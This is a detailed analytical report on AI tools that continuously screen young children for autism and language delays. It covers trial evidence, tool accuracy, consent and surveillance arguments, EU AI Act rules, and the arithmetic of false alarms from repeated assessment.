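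The study of 131 children can't establish whether early diagnosis helped, because nobody assigned children to an early or a late diagnosis. Those diagnosed early may have differed from the others in their symptoms or in how hard their parents pushed for help. Toddlers also change quickly, with or without treatment.

For speech and language, the USPSTF found 17 randomised trials of treatment, with mixed results. Therapy for stuttering reduced it nine months later in both trials that tested it. Of eight trials for language delay, two found that more intensive group training for parents improved children's spoken language, but the other results were inconsistent. Four studies measured early literacy, and only one found a significant gain, in knowledge of letters. None of the trials showed an improvement in children's daily functioning or quality of life.

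Trials of screening itself are much rarer. Jonsdottir, Saemundsen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating screening for autism spectrum disorder using cluster randomization*, knew of no earlier study that had randomly assigned children to autism screening or usual care. They randomly divided the 17 health centres in the Reykjavik area into two groups. Nine centres, with 2,531 children due for their 30-month check-up, offered parents the M-CHAT-R/F, the most widely used autism questionnaire. The other eight, with 2,183 children, continued usual care.

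By the end of the follow-up, specialists had diagnosed autism in 2.13% of the children in the screening group and 1.83% of those in usual care. The ratio of the two rates was 1.16 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.75), so screening might have found anywhere from 23% fewer cases to 75% more. The average age at diagnosis was about 55 months in both groups.

This is partly because only 1,586 of the 2,531 children in the screening group took part. Of the 54 children in the full group who turned out to have autism, 18 were diagnosed because of the questionnaire, 11 had passed it, 23 had never taken it, and two were already suspected of having autism. Even a perfect questionnaire could not have sped up diagnosis much, because children in the screening group waited an average of 19 months between referral and diagnosis. Waits are also long in America, where nearly two-thirds of autism centres in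 a 2025 survey had waits of more than four months.

It is also hard for screening to make a difference in Iceland, because children there already have 11 free check-ups before school, with general developmental tests, and almost all attend preschool from age two. The trial tested what an autism questionnaire adds to a system that already monitors children closely, so its results are a poor guide to how screening would work in Laredo.

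Jonsdottir and colleagues also compared the screening group with children outside the capital, where screening had not been randomly assigned. In that comparison, screening appeared to double the rate of diagnosis (a ratio of 2.10). Most of the apparent effect came from differences between the capital and the rest of the country, since the Reykjavik centres without screening also diagnosed far more children. A district that adopts new software and compares itself with its neighbours could likewise mistake regional differences for an effect of the software.

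An Australian trial could add to this evidence. *A Multistate Trial of an Early Surveillance Program for Autism* describes a plan to randomise general practices and recruit about 2,400 children aged 18 to 24 months. But the trial is designed to measure how well doctors identify autistic children, so, like the Icelandic trial, it would not show whether those children do better later.

### How well researchers have tested the AI tools

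A new tool could still change the argument if it identified children with developmental needs much more accurately than a questionnaire does. Arslan and Gül searched for studies of AI screening tools for children up to the age of six and found 16 that met their standards, all on autism. They found nothing as mature for language delay or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder alone, so there is even less evidence for classroom language screeners.

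Four of the tools matter most here. SenseToKnow is a tablet app that records how toddlers respond to short films and games. EarliPoint tracks where a child looks while watching social scenes. Canvas Dx combines a parent's questionnaire, home videos and a clinician's answers. The fourth is an Israeli model that estimates a child's risk from health records up to the age of two. The table lists them alongside the M-CHAT-R/F and a small South Korean study of software that analyses videos of joint attention, a child's ability to share interest in something with another person.

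| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseToKnow | 87.8% | 80.8% | 475 toddlers at routine check-ups |
| EarliPoint | 80.6% | 82.3% | A second group of children, after a first study |
| Canvas Dx | 98.4% | 78.9% | A trial sponsored by the developer |
| Israeli records model | 75.0% | 81.0% | Records of 780,610 children |
| Joint-attention software | 99.2% | 95.5% | 95 children at one centre |
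| M-CHAT-R/F questionnaire | 85% | 99% | More than 16,000 toddlers |

The figures come from very different studies, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Canvas Dx's sensitivity of 98.4% is high, but it applies only to children who got a definite answer, about a third of those referred. The other two-thirds still need a specialist. EarliPoint's specificity fell from 89.9% in its first study to 82.3% in its second, so the share of children without autism whom it wrongly flagged rose from about 10% to about 18%. Drops like this are common when researchers test a tool on new children, and most of the 16 tools have never been tested this way.

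The Israeli study is the most relevant to continuous assessment because it is large and its model uses data that clinics already collect, but its results are among the most modest. The model missed a quarter of the children who later received a diagnosis and flagged about a fifth of those who did not. The study counted children as autistic only if their records contained a diagnosis, so if the model failed to flag an autistic child whom no doctor had recognised, the result would have counted as correct.

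The figures for the M-CHAT-R/F questionnaire also need caution, because many studies don't follow up the children who passed. In Iceland, where a national database made follow-up possible, the questionnaire's sensitivity was 62%.

The highest accuracy figures come from small studies that compare children who already have a diagnosis with typically developing children. These studies leave out the children who are hardest to classify, such as an autistic child with mild symptoms or a child who avoids eye contact because of a language delay. Researchers call the resulting distortion spectrum bias.

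A hypothetical example shows how much a tool's accuracy can differ between a study and a community. Suppose a tool catches 95% of children with marked autism but only 60% of those with mild autism. It also wrongly flags 5% of typically developing children and 40% of children with some other delay. A study that compares only children with marked autism and typically developing children would find 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a community where half the autistic children have mild symptoms and 15% of the other children have another delay, the same tool would have a sensitivity of about 78% and a specificity of about 90%.

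The USPSTF's plan for the American autism update, *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2021), excludes accuracy studies of this kind, so the update would leave out many of the most impressive results for AI tools.

Tools that analyse sound and video, as a classroom monitor would, have some of the weakest support. *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Luo, Yin and Dai, 2026) describes the evidence for both as preliminary. Most developers have built their software on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part they held back. If clips of one child are in both parts, the software may score well partly because it has learned to recognise that child.

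### What device authorisation establishes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised two of these products as medical devices. Canvas Dx received authorisation in 2021 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. EarliPoint received it in 2023 through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

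Authorisation means that a regulator has examined the maker's evidence and accepted the device for a stated use, which is more scrutiny than most tools for assessing children get. But both companies sponsored the main trials of their own products, and neither route to authorisation requires proof that children are better off in the long run. A tool authorised to help clinicians assess children already suspected of having a condition has also not been shown, by that authorisation, to work for a whole kindergarten class.

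Many school products never go through this process. The FDA's authority depends largely on what a maker intends its software to do, and software intended to diagnose or treat a condition can count as a medical device. Companies generally sell reading tests and early-warning systems as educational products. A test like Amira is hard to classify because it both measures reading and screens for dyslexia. In practice, states and districts are left to check such tools, and Arslan and Gül's review offers them little help because it found no mature studies outside autism.

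### The trial that would settle the matter

A convincing trial would randomly assign schools or childcare centres to continuous assessment or usual care, and measure how the children are doing several years later. Both groups would need prompt evaluation and support for any child whom an adult or the software refers. Otherwise the results would mostly reflect how long children waited for help, as those of Iceland's trial partly did. A third group could take a short scheduled test, to show whether continuous assessment has any benefit over a cheaper and less intrusive method.

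If researchers compared only diagnosed children at the end, the monitored schools would have an unfair advantage, because their group would include mild cases that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere and might have turned out well anyway. To avoid this, assessors who don't know which school a child attended would have to test every child, or a random sample, so that researchers could compare all those with the condition, diagnosed or not.

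Such a trial would be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 points on an IQ-type scale, researchers would need about 175 affected children in each group. For developmental language disorder, which affects about 7% of kindergartners, they would have to start with about 2,500 kindergartners per group. If monitoring brought earlier help to only half of the affected children, the average gain would halve and each group would need about 10,000 kindergartners. Randomising whole schools would require even more.

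Supporters of early screening can object that the software would be out of date before trial results arrived. That is a reason to test the whole programme of flags, evaluations and support, and to check the accuracy of each new software version separately.

The cost is less daunting for a government that plans to introduce screening anyway. The USPSTF suggested a stepped-wedge trial, in which every area eventually gets screening and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. It proposed measuring children's education, behaviour, daily functioning and IQ at age six. New Mexico required Amira across the state in a single school year, which left no comparison group. The state could create one when it introduces its next reading test by drawing lots to decide which districts go first.

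## The case for family permission, and the case against continuous monitoring

Even if New Mexico ran such a trial and found that continuous assessment helps children, two groups of critics would still object. One thinks the assessment may be good but wants each family to decide whether its child takes part. The other thinks nobody should monitor children continuously, even with their parents' agreement. People often confuse the two because they turn up in the same campaigns. A consent form would satisfy the 35 New Mexico legislators, who wanted schools to ask parents first, but not Ifeoma Ozoma, who was working to get the software banned.

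### Why parents want the decision

When a system flags a child, her parents take time off work for evaluations, deal with the school and the insurer, and explain to her why she leaves class for therapy. The child has more at stake than anyone, but a five-year-old can't weigh the effects of a label that may follow her through school. Her parents usually have more reason to weigh them carefully than a state education department or a software company does.

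Parents also know things that software can't detect. A classroom microphone would pick up very little speech from a quiet five-year-old whose teacher thinks she is shy. Her mother might know that she talks all evening in Spanish or has had ear infections all winter, and either fact would change how to interpret her score.

These arguments support different rules. Parents' knowledge is a reason to consult them before anyone acts on a flag, and a school could consult them without asking permission to record. The consequences are a reason to give parents a veto. American parents already have one at a later stage, because a school needs their consent before it first evaluates a child for special education. Supporters of family permission want the veto to come earlier, and continuous assessment strengthens their case because software that scores a child every week for a year may gather more about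 her than an evaluation would.

Jennifer Guy, the Los Alamos superintendent, took this position with the state. Reason quotes her objection to requiring children to "submit their voices to the platform". It also reports that Idaho requires Amira too and that six other states have authorised it.

Some parents who refuse may mainly want to know more. For *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues interviewed ten American parents about AI that joins in children's games. The parents saw uses for it but opposed it unless they clearly understood how it works and how it would affect their children in the long run. Ten interviews about play can't show how many parents feel the same way about assessment, but a school that explains its software well might get fewer refusals.

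Even well-informed parents see only how the software treats their own child, and can't tell from that whether it makes more mistakes with children who have accents. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, would keep any AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children out of school contracts until it passes a bias test. An evaluator would submit nearly identical pieces of work, changing only the name and the signs of a pupil's background, and compare the results. Family permission needs this kind of testing behind it because parents would otherwise be agreeing to software that nobody has checked for bias.

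### Children whose parents don't agree

Some families will refuse permission, and others will never return the form. Their children may be the ones who most need help. In Iceland's trial of autism screening, 23 of the 54 autistic children in the screening group never took the questionnaire. Autism was only slightly more common among children who did not take part, at roughly 2.4% compared with just under 2% among those who did, and the difference could easily be chance. The programme missed these 23 children mainly because so many families, for whatever reason, did not take part.

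How people ask for permission greatly affects whether families agree. Dumont-Mathieu and colleagues screened 99% of the families they approached in early learning programmes, and a school that got that response would miss very few children by asking first. A refusal also does less harm if the school offers another way to check the child. A paper test would satisfy a parent like Sally DeRadke in Albuquerque, who objects only to assessment by AI.

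Family permission is much harder to apply to a microphone that records a whole room. If each family independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, only about 36% of classes of 20 would have no refusals. In the other classes, the school would have to override a refusal, give up the recording or find a reliable way to exclude the voices of the children whose families refused. Anyone who takes family permission seriously therefore has good reason to prefer a test that one child takes at a time.

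Parents are also not always the right people to decide. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that oversees the UN treaty on children's rights, warned in its 2021 guidance on the digital environment (General Comment 25) that some parents are a threat to their child's safety. It wants online counselling services to be exempt from parental consent requirements. It also objects to schools using technology to document a child's activity and share it with parents without the child's knowledge or consent. The Committee accepts a parent's consent for a child too young to give her own, but it expects the child to have more say as she matures. On this view, parents hold their authority on the child's behalf, and a 14-year-old's refusal should count for far more than a four-year-old's.

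### Why permission might not be enough

General Comment 25 also supports the case against any continuous monitoring. In it, the UN Committee wrote that digital surveillance of children should not take place "routinely, indiscriminately or without the child's knowledge", or, for very young children, without a parent's knowledge. The Committee also called for a right to object in schools and childcare, and for those in charge always to consider the least intrusive way to achieve their purpose.

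Recording a whole class all term is routine by design. It is also indiscriminate, in the sense that nobody needs a reason to look at a particular child, and a right to object doesn't change either fact. A developer could answer that a language screener is more like a hearing test than surveillance, and the Committee accepts that organisations process children's data to give them educational and health benefits. That answer works well for 16 sentences spoken into a headset but is weaker for months of classroom audio, because the developer would also have to show that nothing less intrusive could find the same children. However, the Committee's guidance is not binding law, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

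The case for such a rule begins with what children need to grow up. Friendship can't survive constant surveillance by a third party, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Privacy and Paternalism*. The article also cites the philosopher Kay Mathiesen, who argues that trusting a child gives her a reason to be trustworthy. Surveillance can reduce trust on both sides even if it uncovers nothing wrong. Citron (2024) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that it also undermines the school's role in educating democratic citizens. Children also need to make mistakes without having them recorded. A teacher who hears a six-year-old stumble over a sentence will probably forget it by the afternoon, but a recording lasts until somebody deletes it.

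Opponents also expect schools and governments to find other uses for the equipment and the data. Student safety monitoring gives them some support, because software that schools bought to prevent suicide has become a source of evidence for discipline. Cai (2026), in *Beyond the Classroom*, describes Gaggle, which scans the school accounts of more than 5.8 million American students for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. The scanning continues outside school hours and on students' own devices when they log in, and a report can reach the police if no administrator is available. Citron argues that surveillance like this raises the risk that schools will suspend Black and Hispanic students for minor offences such as swearing.

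The comparison is imperfect, since schools don't suspend children for speech delays. But a microphone used to assess grammar also picks up swearing, quarrels and whatever children say about home. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe a police tool that scores children's risk of future offending partly from the risk scores of their siblings, friends and parents. The Commission thinks European law probably forbids the tool, but the example shows why some parents worry about where a file on their child might end up.

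The easiest way to prevent such uses is to keep very little data. Schools have a poor record on this. StateScoop's *Stronger privacy protections are needed for digital education, report says* covers a two-year investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which found schools that held students' data indefinitely and left families little recourse. The foundation's report predates today's classroom AI, but Albuquerque announced the deletion of its old Amira recordings only after parents protested.

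Monitoring also burdens some students more than others. Ray and Boitey (2026), in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, report that large urban schools with more low-income and minority students use surveillance technology disproportionately. Cai points out that poorer students often depend on school devices and accounts, so they have less privacy. Developmental assessment could follow the same pattern, since the weakest readers are already recorded most often under New Mexico's schedule.

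### Whether monitoring makes children hold back

If monitoring discourages children from speaking freely or asking for help, researchers should be able to measure the effect, but so far the evidence is thin. Cai cites research in which more than half of monitored students held back their true thoughts online, and concludes that Gaggle suppresses open exploration. The figure isn't enough to show this. It presumably comes from asking students, and Cai gives neither the number of students nor the wording of the question. Teenagers also hold back online because of classmates, parents and the permanence of what they post. Without a comparison with similar unmonitored students, researchers can't tell how much of this caution the software caused.

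The evidence on help-seeking is weaker still. The UN Committee warns that careless safety monitoring may stop a child from reaching a helpline. Cai reports that Gaggle has blocked LGBTQ+ websites, flagged words such as "gay", and in some cases exposed a student's sexual orientation. A student who knows this has good reason not to look for support on a school account. These are reasons to expect some effect on help-seeking, but they don't show how large it is.

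The benefits of safety monitoring are no better documented. Gaggle's claim to have helped save thousands of lives depends on the company's own data, which Cai calls unverifiable. Citron finds little evidence that such systems work as intended.

Even strong findings about teenagers' typing would be weak evidence about five-year-olds. A small child who forgets the microphone is there won't censor herself. Reminding her might change how she talks, but if no one does, her parents are the only people in the family who know it is there. If children do go quiet out of wariness, software that measures speech could also wrongly report a language problem. Anyone selling a classroom monitor should already have tested whether it makes children speak less. Developers could do this by introducing microphones to different classes on different dates and having observers count how often children speak before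 and after.

### Teachers already watch children all day

Good teachers notice which children are struggling, and most parents are grateful for it. Supporters of monitoring can fairly ask why it is worse for software to do the same.

Opponents answer that a teacher's attention moves around the room, and a child can usually tell when the teacher is watching her. They add that the teacher knows the child and forgets most of what the child does, and that nobody can copy a teacher's memory or search it ten years later. But teachers misjudge children too, and, as Casap noted, their impressions leave no record for anyone to check.

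Some designs also remove much of the difference. The Michigan State sensors record no audio or video, and the Buffalo institute plans to analyse recordings on a local computer. A system that kept only a weekly score would leave little for anyone to copy or search. Opponents therefore have to decide whether they object to the record or to the watching. Prompt deletion would largely answer an objection to the record. It would not answer an objection to the watching, but opponents would then have to explain why a silent sensor is worse for a child than an attentive teacher. Their case about records is stronger, and it applies to some extent even to systems that keep almost nothing, because a school that has installed microphones may need only a new contract or a changed setting to start saving the audio.

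A complete ban on continuous monitoring would also leave some children without help. Opponents of monitoring can reply that they accept scheduled tests, so the only children who would lose help are those whom continuous assessment would find and a good scheduled test would miss. Nobody knows how many such children there are. If there are many, a complete ban would be much harder to defend.

### Europe's ban on inferring pupils' emotions

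The European Union has turned part of the opponents' position into law. Its AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this among nine prohibited practices, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, so a parent's consent does not make such a system legal.

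The Act's drafters doubted the science of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they worried about schools' power over pupils. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which the European Commission interprets broadly to include faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm. The Commission's guidelines give examples of what the ban does and does not cover.

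| Use in a school | The Commission's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Noting that a pupil is smiling | Not banned, since it infers no emotion |
| Concluding that a pupil is happy | Banned |
| Tracking a pupil's gaze in an online exam | Not banned, unless the system also detects emotions |
| Inferring pupils' interest or attention | Banned |
| Detecting depression | Banned, and outside the medical exception |
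| Assisting autistic pupils | Allowed under the medical exception |
| Inferring emotions from written text | Outside the ban |

Whether the ban covers a tool that reads faces to look for autism depends largely on how the tool gets from the video to a score. A test that turns gaze directly into a score appears to fall outside the ban because it infers no emotion, but a tool that first classifies a child as looking interested or upset, and then uses that in its score, is covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the law leaves unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, and whether a mood counts as an emotion. A classroom tool that infers attention from children's faces to look for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder is more likely to be banned, because the Commission names attention as something schools may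 not infer.

A tool that falls under the ban could still qualify for the medical exception, but the Commission interprets that exception narrowly. For therapeutic uses, the product must be a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. The school must have an explicit need and no less intrusive way to meet it. It must also limit how long, how widely and on whom it uses the product, and may not use the data for anything else. A short test of a child whom specialists are already assessing might meet these conditions, but a camera that watches every child all year almost certainly would not. Even the Commission's autism example is about helping pupils with autism, for instance to understand other people's emotions. It leaves open whether a school may use emotion recognition to find out who has autism.

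It is also unclear whether the ban covers many nurseries. It applies to pupils of any age, but the Commission's guidelines describe educational institutions as normally accredited and able to award certificates, which many nurseries are not. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and courts could interpret the ban differently.

### Europe's rules for high-risk tools

The Act permits "high-risk" systems, subject to duties that include accuracy, risk management and human oversight. In education, the category includes systems that determine access to education, evaluate learning outcomes or monitor behaviour during tests, according to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It also includes systems that assess what level of education a person should receive. A reading test such as Amira would very probably count.

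A developmental screener fits the education category less clearly but may be high-risk for another reason. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a high-risk system that infers early symptoms of disease from how patients walk. Software that classifies children as "likely autistic" or "not likely" from their gaze or expressions seems to do much the same thing.

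Adding a human reviewer would not take a tool out of the high-risk category, because the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a duty that does not affect classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act exempts some systems under strict conditions, but Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that this exemption does not cover profiling. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's health or behaviour, which fairly describes continuous assessment.

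These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a European school using a screener that does not infer emotions must follow data protection law but has none of the Act's high-risk duties.

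### Five questions that divide the four positions

People who favour early screening, proof of benefit, family permission or no continuous monitoring disagree about five questions:

1. How many false alarms does repeated assessment produce, and what do they do to a child? Supporters of early screening expect most flagged children to gain something from a closer look. Those who want proof first think nobody has shown this for continuous assessment.
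2. Can parents and children give real consent? Family permission is worth little if they can't. Opponents of continuous monitoring would object even if they could.
3. How long should schools and companies keep recordings, scores and flags? Prompt deletion would meet much of the opponents' case, but it would also take away data that developers use to correct mistakes.
4. Does a tool stay accurate for other children and in later years? If it doesn't, a trial's proof of benefit goes out of date, and so does the information on which parents agreed.
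5. Does human review correct the software's mistakes? Early screening depends on this most heavily, because screening every child often produces the most flags for people to check.

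## How many false alarms repeated assessment produces

With continuous assessment, how often the software scores each child and how many worrying scores it takes to raise a flag can matter as much as accuracy on a single test. Arguments about screening tools usually focus on single-test accuracy.

At the 7% base rate given earlier, 70 of 1,000 kindergartners would have developmental language disorder. This example assumes the software has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, roughly what researchers report for the better AI autism tools.

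### One assessment, then nine

A single assessment flags 85% of the 70 children with the disorder, or about 60. It also flags 10% of the 930 children without it, which is 93. So 60 of the 153 flagged children have the disorder, a positive predictive value of 39%.

Suppose the software assesses every child once a month for a nine-month school year, about as often as New Mexico tests its weakest readers, and flags any child with at least one positive result. Assume for now that errors are independent, so a mistake about a child in October doesn't make a mistake in November more likely. A child without the disorder has a 90% chance of passing each time, so the chance of passing all nine times is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%. The other 61%, about 570 children, get at least one false flag. All 70 children with the disorder are almost certain to be flagged as well. That makes about 640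 flagged children, of whom only 11% have the disorder.

If the software flags a child only after three positive results out of nine, there are far fewer false alarms. Among children without the disorder, 38.7% will have no positive results, another 38.7% exactly one, and 17.2% exactly two. That leaves 5.3%, or about 49 children, with three or more. Practically all 70 children with the disorder still reach three, so the positive predictive value rises to 70 out of 119, or 59%. However, this stricter rule flags a child with the disorder more than two months later, because on average she gets her first positive result after just over one assessment and her third after about three and a half.

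Flagging a child after any positive result works badly because it ignores the child's negative results. If errors are independent, a child who tests positive on the first assessment has a 39% chance of having the disorder. A child who tests positive after three negative results has only about a 0.3% chance, because a child with the disorder would rarely test negative three times in a row.

### Errors with a lasting cause

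If errors were independent, a school could do even better by requiring five positive results out of nine. The software would then falsely flag about one child in the whole group and still find nearly all 70 with the disorder. Just running a mediocre test every month would make it almost perfect, which is unrealistic and follows only from assuming that errors are independent.

Repetition removes errors that vary from day to day, such as those due to a cold, a noisy room or a bad night's sleep, but not errors with a lasting cause. If software misinterprets a child's words in September because of her accent, it will probably still do so in May. A child who is still learning English, or is too shy to speak up, may get a misleadingly low score every month, and nine low scores look like strong evidence of a disorder.

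*Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) found that the number of words in a recording and the child's age had the largest effects on speech recognition errors, and that pronunciation and background noise also mattered. Noise and recording length change from day to day, but age and pronunciation change slowly, so averaging a term's recordings does little to reduce errors caused by age and pronunciation.

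The percentages in the table are positive predictive values. The middle column assumes that half the errors on any one day have a lasting cause. Under that assumption, about 47 children without the disorder get a positive result every time, about five with the disorder never get one, and the remaining errors are spread at random among the other children.

| Rule for flagging | All errors independent | Half the errors lasting | All errors lasting |
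|---|---|---|---|
| One assessment | 93 false, 60 true (39%) | 93 false, 60 true (39%) | 93 false, 60 true (39%) |
| Any positive in nine | 570 false, 70 true (11%) | 387 false, 65 true (14%) | 93 false, 60 true (39%) |
| Three positives in nine | 49 false, 70 true (59%) | 55 false, 65 true (54%) | 93 false, 60 true (39%) |
| Five positives in nine | 1 false, 70 true (99%) | 47 false, 65 true (58%) | 93 false, 60 true (39%) |

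In the middle column, requiring three positive results still removes many false alarms, but requiring five removes few more. The software misjudges 47 children every time, so they are flagged however many positive results the rule requires. If all errors are lasting, assessing a child nine times is no more accurate than assessing them once.

### How far repeated scores share errors

To know which column describes a real tool, researchers would have to assess the same children repeatedly and then give them all a full evaluation. Few have done so, and the clearest worked example comes from adult medicine. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) used data on patients who had taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those tested positive again. If the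 errors had been independent, only about 11 would have tested positive again. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.48, very close to the 0.47 implied by the middle column of the table. A stool test is very different from a language test, but the example shows that a half-and-half mixture is realistic.

Reading tests offer indirect evidence about children. Anderson, Alonzo and Tindal (2013), in *Best Practices in Oral Reading Fluency Administration*, analysed tests in which pupils in grades one to five read short passages aloud on two days, a week apart, while trained people counted the words they read correctly in a minute. Depending on the grade, 79% to 95% of the variation in scores on a single passage came from lasting differences between children. Most of these differences are presumably in reading skill, but they would also include other lasting traits, such as nervousness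 with strangers. Repetition could average out at most about a fifth of the variation.

That fifth can still matter to an individual child. A first grader who read 75 words correctly could have had a long-run average anywhere from 55 to 95. Some passages are harder than others, so the developers of DIBELS, the test Los Alamos switched to, have advised giving three and keeping the middle score. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the standard error was 10 to 16 words with one passage and three or four words lower with three. The samples were small, with only 28 children in grade three.

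AI tools can be much less consistent. Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, gave the SenseToKnow tablet app at least twice to 94 children, typically a week apart. They rated each of its measures on a scale where 1 means repeated results agree perfectly. The complexity of a child's head movements scored 0.78, but the delay before a child responded to her name scored 0.28, and how hard she pressed the screen scored 0.25. Repeating the test should help a lot with the last two. However, a high score does not guarantee accuracy, because a measure can be consistently wrong.

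Researchers have directly compared single and repeated screening with autism questionnaires. *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* cites results from a large group of American toddlers, for whom repeated screening raised sensitivity from 38.8% to 49.6% and lowered specificity from 94.9% to 93.7%. If the errors in two rounds had been independent, sensitivity would have been about 63% and specificity about 90%. The actual changes were much smaller, which suggests that the rounds shared many errors, though the changes would also be smaller if some children took the questionnaire only once. *Single and Repeat Screening with the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers-Revised* reports larger changes. In toddlers with a raised likelihood of autism, repeated screening increased sensitivity from 75% to 89% and reduced specificity from 95% to 91%,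 close to what independent errors would produce.

Toddlers change a lot between check-ups, so a second questionnaire months later partly measures new behaviour and can pick up cases the first one missed. *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026) describes an Australian programme that observed children between 12 and 24 months and found 61.5% of those with autism. Adding a check at 42 months raised the figure to an estimated 96.1%. These results support a few checks spread over early childhood more than they support weekly scoring, because two recordings of the same child, made a week apart with the same microphone, probably share more of their errors.

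There is also some evidence for waiting until a worrying result recurs. *Early and repeated screening detects children with persistent attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* found that screening preschoolers in two stages identified lasting cases more accurately than screening them once, mainly because it produced far fewer false positives. But requiring more than one positive result can also miss many children who have the condition. *Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond* reports a sensitivity of only 24% to 51% when researchers required positive results on more than one autism screener.

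### How strict a weekly test must be

Suppose the software checks each child once a week over a 36-week school year and flags a child after one positive result. If a district wants no more than 5% of children without the disorder to be falsely flagged during the year, and errors are independent, each check needs a specificity of at least about 99.86%, since 0.9986^36 ≈ 0.95. That allows about 14 false positives in every 10,000 checks of children without the disorder.

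None of the AI autism tools described earlier comes close to this, as the highest specificity among them was 95.5%. Used weekly, such a tool would falsely flag about 81% of unaffected children in a year. Even with 99% specificity, it would falsely flag 30% of them. For comparison, *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer after false-positive results* reports about a 20% chance of at least one false positive for women who have ten mammograms, one every two years starting at 50, whereas a weekly classroom tool would assess a child ten times in ten weeks.

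Lasting errors make the requirement easier to meet. If all errors were lasting, a weekly specificity of 95% would be enough, because the software would flag the same 5% of children every week. A real tool would need a weekly specificity between 95% and 99.86%. Its developer can find the exact figure only by running the tool week after week on children whose needs specialists have established.

A developer could reach 99.86% by making the threshold stricter, but the software would miss more children each week. In the worked example, sensitivity in any one week would fall from 85% to about 25%, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. This would hardly matter if errors were independent from week to week, because the software would still flag a child with the disorder after about four weeks on average. But if errors were lasting, it would never flag a child whose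 score always falls just short of the threshold.

It is also hard to prove that a test is this specific. Even if the software made no false flags, a developer would need about 2,100 checks, each on a different unaffected child, to be 95% confident of meeting the standard. Repeated checks on one child share too many errors to count as separate evidence. Requiring several positive results, or averaging scores over a term, is a more practical way to limit false alarms than making a weekly test nearly perfect.

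### Deriving the threshold from costs

So far we have taken the threshold as given. One way to choose it is to compare the harm from a false alarm, C_FP, with the harm from missing a child who has the need, C_FN. Let p be the probability that a child has the need.

If the software flags the child, there is a probability of 1 − p that the flag is a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not flag her, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is better when

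p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a child is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. This reasoning comes from a model by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* adapts the model to explain when doctors refer patients.

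*A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds* (Sheldrick, Breuer and colleagues, 2016) simulates how paediatricians refer children with developmental and behavioural disorders. It assumes that a paediatrician regrets a missed child three times as much as an unnecessary referral, which implies referring a child when the chance of a disorder reaches 25%. It also tests ratios from one to five, which imply thresholds from 50% down to 17%. In the worked example, a child with a positive result on a single assessment has a 39% chance of the disorder, which justifies a flag at a threshold of either 10% or 25%. If the software flags children for any positive result in nine assessments, the flagged children have an 11% chance on average, which is just above the 10% threshold but below the 25% one.

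The formula's most important assumption is that the software's scores are true probabilities, so that one in ten of the children it scores at 10% has the need. Developers often train and test software on groups in which about half the children have the condition. In such a group, a positive result from the example tool would mean an 89% chance of the disorder. Software that used this figure in an ordinary classroom would report 89% for a child whose real chance was 39%. Scores can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group, such as children with an unfamiliar accent.

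The formula also treats each decision as final. But the software will score the child again soon, so not flagging her today may only delay help briefly. If a month's delay is about as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging her now rather than next month is 50%, even if missing her altogether would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. This is a good reason to let evidence build up, unless the software makes the same mistake every month and never flags her.

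A third assumption is that the harms are the same for every child and do not depend on how many other children the software flags. Neither is quite true. A false alarm does more harm to a family that loses a day's pay for each appointment, and more harm to other children when the queue for evaluation is long.

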